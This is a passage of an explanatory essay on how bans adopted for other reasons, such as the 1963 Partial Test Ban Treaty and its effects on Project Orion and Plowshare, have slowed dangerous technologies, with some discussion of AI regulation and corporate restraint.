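# How bans and controls adopted for other reasons affect dangerous technologies

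## What these restrictions are and how they can slow a technology

An incidental restriction is a ban, rule or voluntary halt that affects a dangerous technology but was adopted mainly for another reason. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, largely because the public feared radioactive fallout. Members of the US Congress who object to the destruction of embryos have kept regulators from even considering trials of embryo editing. Towns that reject data centers over electricity bills and noise also turn away some of the machines that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI). Several of these technologies also raise concerns about catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or lasting damage to civilization.

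Such a restriction can be a permanent ban or a moratorium, which is a temporary halt with or without a fixed end date. Its legal form also varies. The embryo rule, for example, is an appropriations rider, a condition in a yearly spending law that bars an agency from spending money on a stated purpose. It lapses unless Congress renews it.

### Aims and effects

Incidental restrictions differ in how much the people who adopted them were thinking about the danger. Some rules have an unrelated aim. Copyright law protects writers and artists, and a court can apply it to the books on which a company trained a model without considering whether the model is dangerous. Other rules have mixed aims. Some supporters of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty wanted cleaner air, some wanted to slow the arms race, and many wanted both. A company or government may also restrain itself to look responsible, as when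 a firm holds back a product because a scandal would drive away customers. These kinds can be hard to tell apart, because a legislature has hundreds of members with their own reasons, and people often give a respectable reason in public for a vote they cast on other grounds.

A rule can have effects unrelated to its purpose, because it restricts conduct regardless of why it was adopted. A zoning board that refuses a building over noise also stops the research that the building would have housed. A rule aimed at a harm can even make that harm worse. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by the American economist Bruce Yandle, gives an example from car exhaust. Regulators required catalytic converters, which work only with unleaded gasoline. Because unleaded gasoline cost more, thrifty drivers used leaded, ruined their converters, and polluted more than they would have if the government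 had asked for slight changes to engines instead.

How much an incidental restriction reduces a danger depends on overlap and displacement. Overlap is the extent to which what a rule restricts is also what makes the technology dangerous. A limit on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, has a large overlap if the most dangerous models need the most compute, and a small one if a clever method lets a model that uses little compute do the same damage. Displacement is the share of restricted work that moves to another place, actor or method instead of stopping. If all the work moves, even a rule with perfect overlap stops none of it.

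### From a grievance to a rule

People act sooner on a harm they can picture happening to them than on a remote one. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested this for AI with 1,063 Americans, using 18 messages on six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by those about children, and messages about human extinction came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, which suggests that the size of a harm does not put people off. Extinction by AI may be less compelling because it has no precedent that people can recall.

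The test ranked messages by what people said would move them, which is weaker evidence than a count of letters to Congress. In the team's focus groups, people who worried a lot about jobs rarely connected that worry with politics. But search data are consistent with the test's results. Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no public searches for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

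A larger set of experiments supports the ranking. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people headlines about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the three experiments had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, who worried much more about present harms than about future catastrophe. Reading about catastrophe raised their fear of it but did not lower their concern about present harms.

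A small group with a grievance has the most influence at a veto point, a body or step in a decision that can stop a project on its own. Zoning boards, funding committees and ethics panels are all veto points. Opponents need to win at only one of them, so each additional veto point makes a project less likely to go ahead. If a project needs approval from five bodies, and each independently approves nine projects in ten, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of going ahead. With ten such bodies, the chance falls to 35%.

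By the same arithmetic, a local veto may do little to slow a technology as a whole. If the builders can try three towns, each with its own five bodies, the chance that at least one town lets them in is about 93%. A veto over a site is effective at blocking that site but not at slowing the industry, unless many places refuse at once or the veto applies to a step that every builder must pass.

Officials at a veto point also have reason to lean toward refusal. Newspapers name the victims when a regulator approves something that goes wrong, but the people who would have benefited from something it refused mostly never find out. Critics of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, have made this argument for decades. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* contrasts a child harmed by a new drug, filmed in a hospital bed by television crews, with the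 patients whom a delay harms out of sight. A writer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls wrongful refusals a "media non-event" and adds that drug companies seldom protest because they have to face the same agency again.

Both sources are hostile, and they overstate the asymmetry. Fierce Pharma's *'Like talking to a brick wall'* describes a Senate hearing that criticized the FDA for its refusals. A patient advocate testified that the agency had sent at least 23 rejection letters for rare disease therapies since the start of 2025. These patients knew which treatment they were waiting for, and they had an organization to speak for them. Future users of an unfinished technology don't know what they are waiting for and have no such organization, so the tilt toward refusal is probably strongest for new technologies, provided some official has the power to refuse them.

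### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some rules last for decades partly because businesses benefit from them, not only because of moral feeling or cautious officials. The economist Bruce Yandle went to Washington in the 1970s to teach regulators economics. He was surprised to find that many already knew plenty, and that industry was sometimes afraid he would succeed in abolishing the costly rules it faced. His "bootleggers and Baptists" explanation is named after two groups that supported laws closing American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut competitors one day a week. Regulators were content too, since a uniform closing day is easy to enforce.

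Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle stated the theory more sharply: durable social regulation arises when both groups want it. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state publicly, and the bootleggers bring money. One of his cases is the northern spotted owl. From the early 1990s, court decisions and federal rules to protect the bird closed more than five million acres of public forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose sharply, and its earnings in one quarter were 81% higher than a year earlier.

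The important part of the theory for dangerous technologies is that a commercial ally pushes a rule toward whatever hurts its rivals, which may differ from whatever is dangerous. Yandle observed that bootleggers would never have backed a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because they wanted less competition and didn't object to alcohol. In his 1977 example, Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, which clean the smoke, even if the plant burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern states and most environmental groups were delighted.

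The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the largest AI developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many of the advocates are sincere, but worries that complicated rules cost small firms proportionately more than large ones, so leading companies can use public fear to keep newcomers out. This argument rests on incentives, which alone cannot establish that a given rule came about this way. A rule can also be useful even if somebody profits from it, as the protection of the owls' trees was.

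### Restraint as a costly signal

When a company or government gives something up to look responsible, observers have to judge whether it is sincere. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would find the sacrifice too great. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the textbook example of a country that mobilizes troops in a crisis. Mobilizing requires a sacrifice that talking does not, so rivals learn that the country cares enough to make it.

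The cost can fall at different times. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes four arrangements. An actor can make a public promise, which costs it something only if it breaks it. It can spend money at the start that it can't recover, for instance by building a testing facility. It can accept a continuing cost, such as years of inspections. Or it can pay up front for something that later earns back part of the money, as research into more interpretable AI models might.

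A recent case shows how hard such signals are to interpret. On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company judged the model too capable at breaking into computer systems and gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic gave up sales, which an indifferent company would have been reluctant to do, but the announcement also advertised the model as extraordinary. The restraint covered only one model for a while, and by June customers were using a successor, Mythos 5. This time the US government intervened, with a directive that Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes as lasting less than three weeks.

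Companies can change their own promises even more easily. Anthropic amended one of its core safety commitments as competition grew, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety".

Patell and Guest identify a deeper problem in their analysis of governments. If the eventual prize is large enough, an insincere actor will make almost any sacrifice to seem restrained now, then break its word once it has the advantage. Intentions can also change, because new people take office and the same people may want different things once they have more power. A costly signal is therefore good evidence of the sender's present intentions but weaker evidence of how the sender will act when restraint would matter most.

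### Less use, slower progress

Many incidental restrictions allow research but block use, for example by keeping a product off the market or a plant from opening. They can still slow a technology by limiting how much of it is built, because the cost of a technology can fall as production grows. This pattern is called the learning curve, and the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright described it for aircraft in 1936. In technologies that follow it, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by roughly the same percentage. Solar panels are the standard example in Our World in Data's *Learning curves*. Their price fell by about 20% with each doubling for more than four decades, from $106 to $0.38 per watt.

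Suppose a hypothetical technology has the same 20% rate and starts at $100 a unit, while an established rival costs $50. Without a restriction, the new technology's cumulative production doubles every two years. With a restriction that closes off enough of the market, doubling takes five years.

| | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings in ten years | 5 | 2 |
| Unit cost after ten years | $33 | $64 |
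| Year in which it undercuts the rival | about 6 | about 16 |

The technology arrives about nine years late, even though nobody has forbidden any research. The delay also lengthens itself, because fewer people buy a product that stays expensive, and production then takes longer to double.

The example overstates the effect of experience by assuming that it causes the whole fall in cost. Some of the correlation arises because cheaper goods sell more, and costs also fall because of discoveries made elsewhere. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) separated these effects using records of American arms production in the Second World War, when output depended on military need rather than price. Monthly output of one Ford armored car dropped after peaking in September 1943, but the hours of labor per car kept falling as the total number built rose. Across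 the paper's data, which include cost records for more than 500 products, experience accounted for about half of the decline in cost and a general trend over time for the other half.

If that split holds for the invented technology, the restricted version costs about $46 after ten years instead of $64, and it undercuts its rival in about year nine. The delay shrinks from nine years to under three. Products also varied widely in how much experience mattered, and Our World in Data notes that most technologies, including bicycles and refrigerators, do not follow such a curve. Blocking use slows some technologies considerably but many others only slightly. It may hardly slow a weapon or laboratory technique that needs no mass market before it becomes dangerous.

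### What the surveys found

Three writers associated with AI risk have looked for technologies that people could have pursued but did not. They were responding to a widespread belief that anything useful will eventually be built, whatever anyone does.

Katja Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that restraint is not radical. She listed technologies that she guessed were valuable but that concern about safety or ethics had slowed drastically, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and much medical research. In one of her examples, the FDA barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also observed that quite different countries had often adopted similar caution without a treaty, as with human cloning.

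Grace added that economic pressure to develop a technology is often weaker than people assume, even when nobody objects to the technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria. Bacterial disease was killing some 300,000 Americans a year, but no one seriously tried to turn the mold into a drug until 1939.

Grace's list of slowed technologies cannot show how often attempts to slow a technology succeed, because it leaves out the failures. Most of its entries also involve objections to the technology itself, so they are better evidence for restraint in general than for restraint by rules adopted for other reasons. One entry that does fit comes from Grace's experience surveying AI researchers, where data protection law and ethics review took up perhaps more than half of the effort, though neither was meant to restrict surveys about AI.

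In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas paid more attention to causes. Some of the technologies he listed arrived decades or centuries late for reasons that had little to do with danger.

| Cause of delay | Maas's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy improvement | The flying shuttle, which came to weaving in 1733 after some five thousand years |
| Doubt about the law | Mechanized sawmills in England |
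| Local taste | Electric cars, which lost ground in the early 1900s when buyers came to see gasoline cars as more masculine |
| Government policy | Firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, for 250 years |
| Bureaucratic infighting | India's nuclear weapons program |
| Earlier technical choices | Neural networks, after funding and hardware had favored another approach to AI |

Sawmills are an especially clear example of an incidental restriction. For centuries, investors stayed away from them because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed the machines.

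Maas also gathered projects that governments deliberately dropped. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust", and a Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early internet-like network. Some projects ended because of cost, doubts that they would work, or disputes between offices, and a few because of concern about risk, treaties or public opinion.

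Maas warned that people underestimate how common restraint has been, because dangerous weapons that exist are hard to forget while proposals that nobody built are barely remembered. It is also easy to conclude that a project a state abandoned could never have worked, and that the state would have pursued it if it could. Correcting for these biases can go too far, since some of the projects really were hopeless. Maas also did not expect AI to be easy to restrain. Several abandoned technologies would have taken a long time to pay off, had no profitable uses along the way and were controlled by a single institution, and little of this is true of AI.

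The third survey goes deeper into fewer cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held off because of harms that would have fallen on others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, and his colleague Rick Korzekwa drew out the lessons in 2023, in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

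In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which gives an answer much faster than waiting for them to fall ill. Korzekwa thought such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss from the delay at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. The first covid challenge trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. The obstacle was the institutional review board, a committee that must approve research on human beings. American law established these boards in 1974 to protect research subjects. Board members are held responsible if a volunteer dies, but not if a vaccine is delayed.

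Korzekwa concluded that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules back them up. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers would have been fined and might also have lost its place in medicine. Scientists have unusual influence while a field is young, and small advocacy groups have stopped outdoor geoengineering experiments. Opponents can keep citing accidents and scandals for decades. Korzekwa also saw a learning curve in nuclear power, where building fewer plants gave the industry fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

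Korzekwa himself named the main weakness of the evidence, which is that an enormous benefit to society tempts only those who can collect it. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but it is unclear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling them two months sooner. Much of the gain from nuclear power is cleaner air, which nobody charges for. The temptation that people resisted may have been nearer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Korzekwa expected the gains from AI to be easier to capture than those from nuclear power or geoengineering, and he pointed to the $10 billion that Microsoft had just invested in the AI company OpenAI. He was unsure how AI compares with drug development. If he was right, norms strong enough to hold back nuclear power or geoengineering might not hold back AI. He also saw a risk that norms would not be enough because a single AI system might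 endanger everyone, whereas preventing half of all nuclear plants removes about half of their risk.

### Five questions

Whether an incidental restriction reduced a danger is a matter of particulars, and five questions bring them out.

1. What reason did its authors give, and does the record suggest that it was their real one?
2. How large was the overlap between what they restricted and what made the technology dangerous?
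3. How much of the work was displaced to another country, company or method?
4. How long did the restriction last? A rider needs renewal every year. A state law can fall to pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Yandle's coalitions can hold a rule in place for decades, until a new technology or a change in prices gives one of the partners a reason to leave.
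5. What was the aftermath? Work may resume where it stopped, or the field may have lost its people and its funding in the meantime. A halt may prepare the ground for a deliberate safety rule, or leave behind an industry determined never to let one pass.

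## Radioactive fallout and the 1963 nuclear test ban

Fallout is the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles, sometimes thousands of miles away. In the 1950s, weapons testing went from a military matter to a public concern because people feared that fallout was contaminating children's food. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal, and the two superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

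### From the Pacific to the milk supply

In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The testers expected a force of 8 megatons (equal to 8 million tons of TNT), but the actual force was 15 megatons. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of them. A military analysis written that May found that a bomb of this size contaminates about 5,000 square miles badly enough to endanger human life (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

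The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, denied that testing harmed anyone's health, but its own studies were less reassuring. They raised particular concern about strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that behaves like calcium in the body. Cows eat it with contaminated grass, it passes into their milk, and children who drink the milk store it in their bones and teeth. In 1959, news reports described radioactive deposits in wheat and milk from the northern United States. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* connects this news with the growing protests.

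In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers began collecting baby teeth at the end of 1958. Their first results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 in the teeth had risen during the 1950s. Parents could understand this finding more easily than arguments about missile accuracy, which most people could not judge.

### A ban that needed no inspectors

Governments also had diplomatic reasons to stop testing. President Eisenhower complained in May 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth moral isolation. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March 1958, and that autumn the three nuclear powers began a moratorium while they negotiated a ban on all tests.

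Those negotiations stalled over whether cheating could be detected. Other countries can collect debris from an explosion in the air, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. In the summer of 1958, an international conference of experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons (5,000 tons of TNT). The following January, President Eisenhower's science advisers announced that detection was much harder. They were relying on an air force analysis that had substantially overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The analysis was so secret that several years passed before a review exposed the error.

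American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for 20 visits a year, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than two or three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country's position was.

A ban that left out underground tests avoided the problem. Some of those who first proposed one wanted testing to continue. In September 1958 Edward Teller, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, was looking for a partial ban that would permit some underground tests. In January 1959 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning only atmospheric tests until the powers agreed on how to verify a wider ban. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, objected that countries seeking their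 first bomb could use the loophole. Eisenhower still offered Moscow an atmospheric ban that April, but Khrushchev turned it down.

The moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the superpowers exploded more than 200 weapons in the next sixteen months. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both governments wanted an agreement, and the partial ban was the one they could agree on. Teller still opposed it.

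### Kennedy's four reasons

President Kennedy defended the treaty on television the day after negotiators in Moscow finished the text. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he argued, in this order, that the treaty could reduce tension with the Soviet Union, free the world from fallout, slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and limit the arms race.

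In arguing for cleaner air, Kennedy said that the number of children with cancer from fallout might seem small next to natural hazards, but that the loss of even one life should concern everyone. A federal study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. That is a serious harm, but far smaller than the 300 million deaths that Kennedy said a nuclear war could cause in under an hour.

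Declassified records provide strong evidence that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was a motive for the treaty. In March 1963, Kennedy told reporters that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. His advisers worried most about China and hoped that a treaty would at least isolate it. They considered joint military action with Moscow against the Chinese program, but Khrushchev ignored the American envoy's hints.

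The claim about the arms race is more doubtful. Kennedy conceded that the treaty would not reduce stockpiles or stop weapons production, and he assured viewers that nothing other countries could test under it would offset American strength. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. They supported it only on conditions that protected continued testing and improved the monitoring of other countries.

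The treaty's limits on weapons were only partly incidental, because some of the people who drafted it wanted to slow the spread of the bomb. Public concern about fallout made the treaty popular, but it left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September 1963.

### What the treaty forbids

The operative rule is in Article I, which the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964) prints in full. Each party must prevent, and must not carry out, any nuclear explosion at a place it controls if the explosion is:

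- in the atmosphere or in outer space;
- under water, whether in territorial waters or on the high seas;
- in any other environment, if it causes radioactive debris to be present outside the country's own territory.

The treaty bans underground explosions that spread radioactive debris across a border, but it does not otherwise limit the number or size of underground tests. It also forbids parties to encourage or take part in anyone else's banned explosions.

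The ban covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapons tests. In a report to Kennedy, quoted in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, Acting Secretary of State George Ball explained that the negotiators included the phrase because, without additional controls, nobody could reliably tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test.

The treaty has no end date. A party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject threaten its supreme interests. An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all three original ones (the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain), so each of those three can veto an exception for a favored project.

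The debris clause proved hard to apply. The treaty does not define debris, and the National Security Archive (2013) found that American officials took the word to include radioactive gases, while Soviet officials counted only particles. On January 15, 1965, a Soviet underground explosion released debris that American instruments picked up in the Far East. The Soviet ambassador denied that any had crossed the border. In December 1970, an American test called Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air, and Canada detected particles from it. The United States then stopped underground testing for six months to improve its containment methods, but neither leak ended the treaty.

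### Project Orion

Project Orion was a plan for a spacecraft that would throw atomic bombs behind it and be pushed forward by the blasts, with shock absorbers to protect the crew. General Atomic, a company in San Diego, began work on it in 1958. In *Death of a Project* (1965), the physicist Freeman Dyson explained why he and other members of the team thought nothing else could compete with it.

The exhaust of a chemical rocket leaves at no more than about 4 kilometers per second. If a nuclear reactor heats the gas, the exhaust can reach about 8. A rocket's starting weight roughly triples each time the total change in speed its mission requires grows by one exhaust velocity. A mission that requires 16 kilometers per second therefore needs a starting weight about 81 (3⁴) times the final weight with chemical rockets and about 9 (3²) times with reactor rockets. A bomb's debris moves much faster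 than either exhaust, and it touches the ship too briefly to do more than superficial damage. The team designed a version to carry eight people and 100 tons of cargo to Mars and back.

The project never had a secure sponsor. The Pentagon's research agency dropped it in 1960, and the air force, which took it over, could legally pay only for military work. Nobody had a convincing military reason to go to Mars, so Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refused to let the project grow. NASA, the civilian space agency, stayed away at first because the program was secret and military, and later because it feared a public disaster. Dyson wrote that any responsible official thinking of Orion would picture a shipload of bombs going off at once and wiping out half of Florida. The project spent only $10 million in seven years.

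The dates do not fit well with the popular story that the test ban treaty alone ended Orion, a version of which appears in the San Diego Reader's *The amazing San Diego atomic put put rocket*. NASA first took an official interest in Orion in 1963, the year of the treaty, and work continued until January 1965, when the air force would no longer pay alone and NASA declined to contribute. Dyson held four groups responsible: the Defense Department, NASA's leaders, the treaty's promoters, and scientists who took no interest in rockets. He wrote that most of the treaty's promoters had never heard of Orion.

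The research ended for lack of a customer, but the treaty made it very difficult for anyone to revive it. Even a rich and willing sponsor could not legally have flown the ship, because every flight would have required nuclear explosions in space. A new sponsor would have had to win Moscow's consent to an amendment or persuade its own government to leave the treaty. Dyson later told the documentary maker Retro Report that ratification "meant death to Orion". By the time of ratification, he had turned against testing and had testified at the Senate hearings on the treaty.

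The treaty's effect on Orion was more clearly incidental than its effect on the weapons program, since hardly anyone wrote or supported the treaty to stop work on a spaceship. Dyson called Orion the first major expansion of technology in modern history to be suppressed for political reasons. He accepted that many readers would welcome the precedent, because it might be better to delay a technology with both good and evil uses until people are organized to cope with it.

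### Project Plowshare

The Atomic Energy Commission started Project Plowshare in 1957 to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions, such as digging harbors and canals and freeing natural gas from rock. Its best-known experiment, Sedan, took place in Nevada in July 1962. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2000), a 104-kiloton charge buried 635 feet down moved 12 million tons of earth and left a crater 1,280 feet across.

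The treaty restricted nuclear excavation more than the use of nuclear explosions to free natural gas. An excavation charge has to break the surface to throw the earth aside, so it also releases radioactive material into the air. An explosion to free gas is supposed to stay sealed deep underground. After 1963 the United States could still do both, but it could excavate only where the radioactive debris would not drift into another country.

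The treaty's ban on spreading fallout across borders was a serious obstacle to the most ambitious plan for nuclear excavation, a new canal across Central America, where no route is far from a border. But the engineering was also unproven. The federal commission that studied the canal concluded in 1970 that neither the technical feasibility nor the international acceptability of nuclear excavation had been established. Public opposition had helped to stop another excavation before the treaty. In 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission shelved Project Chariot, a plan to blast a harbor in Alaska, after protests from Inupiat villagers and biologists.

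Using nuclear explosions to produce natural gas is a useful comparison because the treaty mostly didn't restrict it. In December 1967 the government and industry carried out their first joint explosion, Gasbuggy, in New Mexico. Plowshare carried out 27 tests in all, the last in 1973. The program closed at the end of 1975 because of economic and environmental concerns, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015). If the treaty had been the main cause of the program's end, the gas work should have continued after the excavation plans ended, but it ended too.

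The Soviet Union was bound by the same treaty, and it carried out 124 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988, according to Norris and Cochran's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. The state conducted the explosions for its own use and did not need to persuade people living nearby. In 1979 officials set off a small nuclear device in a Ukrainian coal mine to clear it of methane. They evacuated the town's 8,000 residents under the pretense of a civil defense drill and never told them about the blast. Miners went back to work the next day, and the methane soon returned.

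But only five of the 124 explosions were for large-scale excavation. The first, in January 1965, created a reservoir in Kazakhstan and released the debris that the Americans detected abroad. Forty-two were for making underground cavities, and 39 were for sending sound waves through the earth to study its structure. The treaty may well have discouraged Soviet excavation, although Soviet engineers may also have found other uses more practical. In the United States, the treaty limited what Plowshare could offer, while cost and opposition ended the program.

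### Tests before and after 1963

The table shows what happened to American and Soviet weapons testing. It includes peaceful explosions and leaves out 28 joint American-British tests. The American figures are sums of the Department of Energy's yearly totals, and the Soviet figures come from the official Russian list that Norris and Cochran used.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tests to the end of 1962 | 300 | 221 |
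| Tests in 1963 | 43 | 0 |
| Tests from 1964 onward | 683 (to 1992) | 494 (to 1990) |
| Average per year to 1962, from the first test | 17 | 16 |
| Average per year from 1964 to the last test | 24 | 18 |

The averages before the treaty include both the moratorium years, when testing stopped, and the rush of tests in 1961 and 1962. The United States never again matched its 96 tests of 1962. Even so, the treaty moved testing underground rather than reducing it to a low level.

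Test explosions became smaller after the 1963 ban. Norris and Cochran estimate the combined force of all Soviet tests at 285 megatons, of which 220 came in 1961 and 1962. After 1963 the Soviet total was 38 megatons, about the same as the American one. The largest Soviet bomb, of 50 megatons, exploded in the air in October 1961, and nothing close to that size could be tested underground without breaking the surface. Explosions of around a megaton could be contained underground, and the Soviet Union conducted one of about 1.2 megatons in 1966.

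Smaller explosions were enough for most weapons design. In a hydrogen bomb, a first nuclear explosion sets off a second, more powerful stage, and designers can test the first stage alone. About 63% of all Soviet tests were below 20 kilotons, and Norris and Cochran infer that many were probably tests of first stages. American laboratories also used underground tests to design new warheads and check that modified ones worked. In 1973 the Pentagon's research director said that testing also kept trained scientists from losing interest in nuclear work.

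Some experiments could not be done underground. Before the treaty, the Soviet Union had launched missiles with live warheads and exploded them at the end of their flight. It had also set off bombs in space, probably to develop missile defenses. Under the treaty, neither superpower could repeat such tests. The Pentagon tried to gain some of the missing knowledge from France, which had not signed the treaty and was still testing in the Pacific. When the Pentagon proposed in 1972 to collect data at the French tests, the State Department objected that this might amount to taking part in a banned explosion, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled it. In 1973 the Pentagon won approval to use helicopters to send radar signals through a French mushroom cloud to aid American missile defense.

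The treaty may also have helped to prevent some extreme weapons from being built. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas lists treaty commitments among the reasons the United States gave up a range of exotic nuclear delivery systems. He also mentions Teller's plans for a 10,000-megaton bomb, which was never built. However, the treaty can only partly explain the absence of giant bombs. Kennedy said in his address that the United States had already chosen lighter and more efficient weapons over very large ones.

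The treaty was not a strong barrier to new nuclear powers either. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, fourteen months after the treaty was signed. US intelligence analysts concluded that year that the cost of testing underground would not deter a country that wanted the bomb, and that one test might be enough for a simple design.

### Whether the treaty delayed a complete ban

Critics of the partial ban argue that it removed the visible harm but let the arms race continue. Burr and Montford call it a public health success, but conclude that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. No government seriously tried to revive the complete ban until Jimmy Carter became president in 1977. Carter's officials argued for it mainly as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which was a more abstract concern than strontium in milk.

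The way officials handled radioactive leaks from underground tests is good evidence that they understood the political value of invisible testing and thought news of fallout could still threaten the program. From the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union mostly kept their complaints about each other's debris private. In 1971 an American diplomat told a British colleague this was a "gentlemen's agreement" that benefited both sides. The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to contain its explosions better, partly to limit opposition to nuclear testing in general.

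The criticism is weaker for 1963, because no complete ban was available then. Five years of negotiations had failed over inspections, and nine years of alarm about fallout had not overcome the military's resistance. Without the partial treaty, atmospheric testing would probably have continued for a while. It might eventually have caused enough anger to force a complete ban, but more people would have become ill in the meantime. The criticism is stronger for the following decade, when the Joint Chiefs still opposed a complete ban and faced much less public pressure to accept one.

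Defenders reply that the treaty was a first step. Kennedy called it an "opening wedge" in the campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons, and its preamble commits the parties to seek an end to all tests. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty followed in 1968. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1976 they applied the same limit to individual peaceful explosions. The order of events does not prove that the first treaty caused the later ones. The 150-kiloton limit was high, since most tests were far smaller. President Nixon accepted it after rejecting a Soviet proposal for a complete ban.

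The defenders' better evidence is that France and China, which never signed the treaty, also stopped testing in the atmosphere. Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* (2013) credits the treaty with creating an international norm against atmospheric tests. France stopped in 1974 after protests from its Pacific neighbors and a ruling by the International Court of Justice, and China stopped in 1980. In 1996 both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones.

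The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had still not entered into force in October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Neither country has announced a nuclear test explosion since the early 1990s. North Korea is the only country known to have tested in this century, and it conducted all six of its tests underground.

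## Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

Biological weapons spread disease among people, animals or crops. The United States had been making them since the Second World War. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that it would give them up, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. He gave up a whole class of weapon and asked for nothing in return, whereas the test ban had bound three governments and let them all continue testing underground. Most of the scandals behind the decision involved chemical weapons, which the United States kept.

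### Dead sheep and tear gas

In March 1968, several thousand sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, soon after a military jet sprayed VX, a nerve agent that makes the muscles seize up, over the nearby Dugway Proving Ground. Television reports in early 1969 brought the army's chemical and biological programs to a much wider audience, as Tucker recounted in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002).

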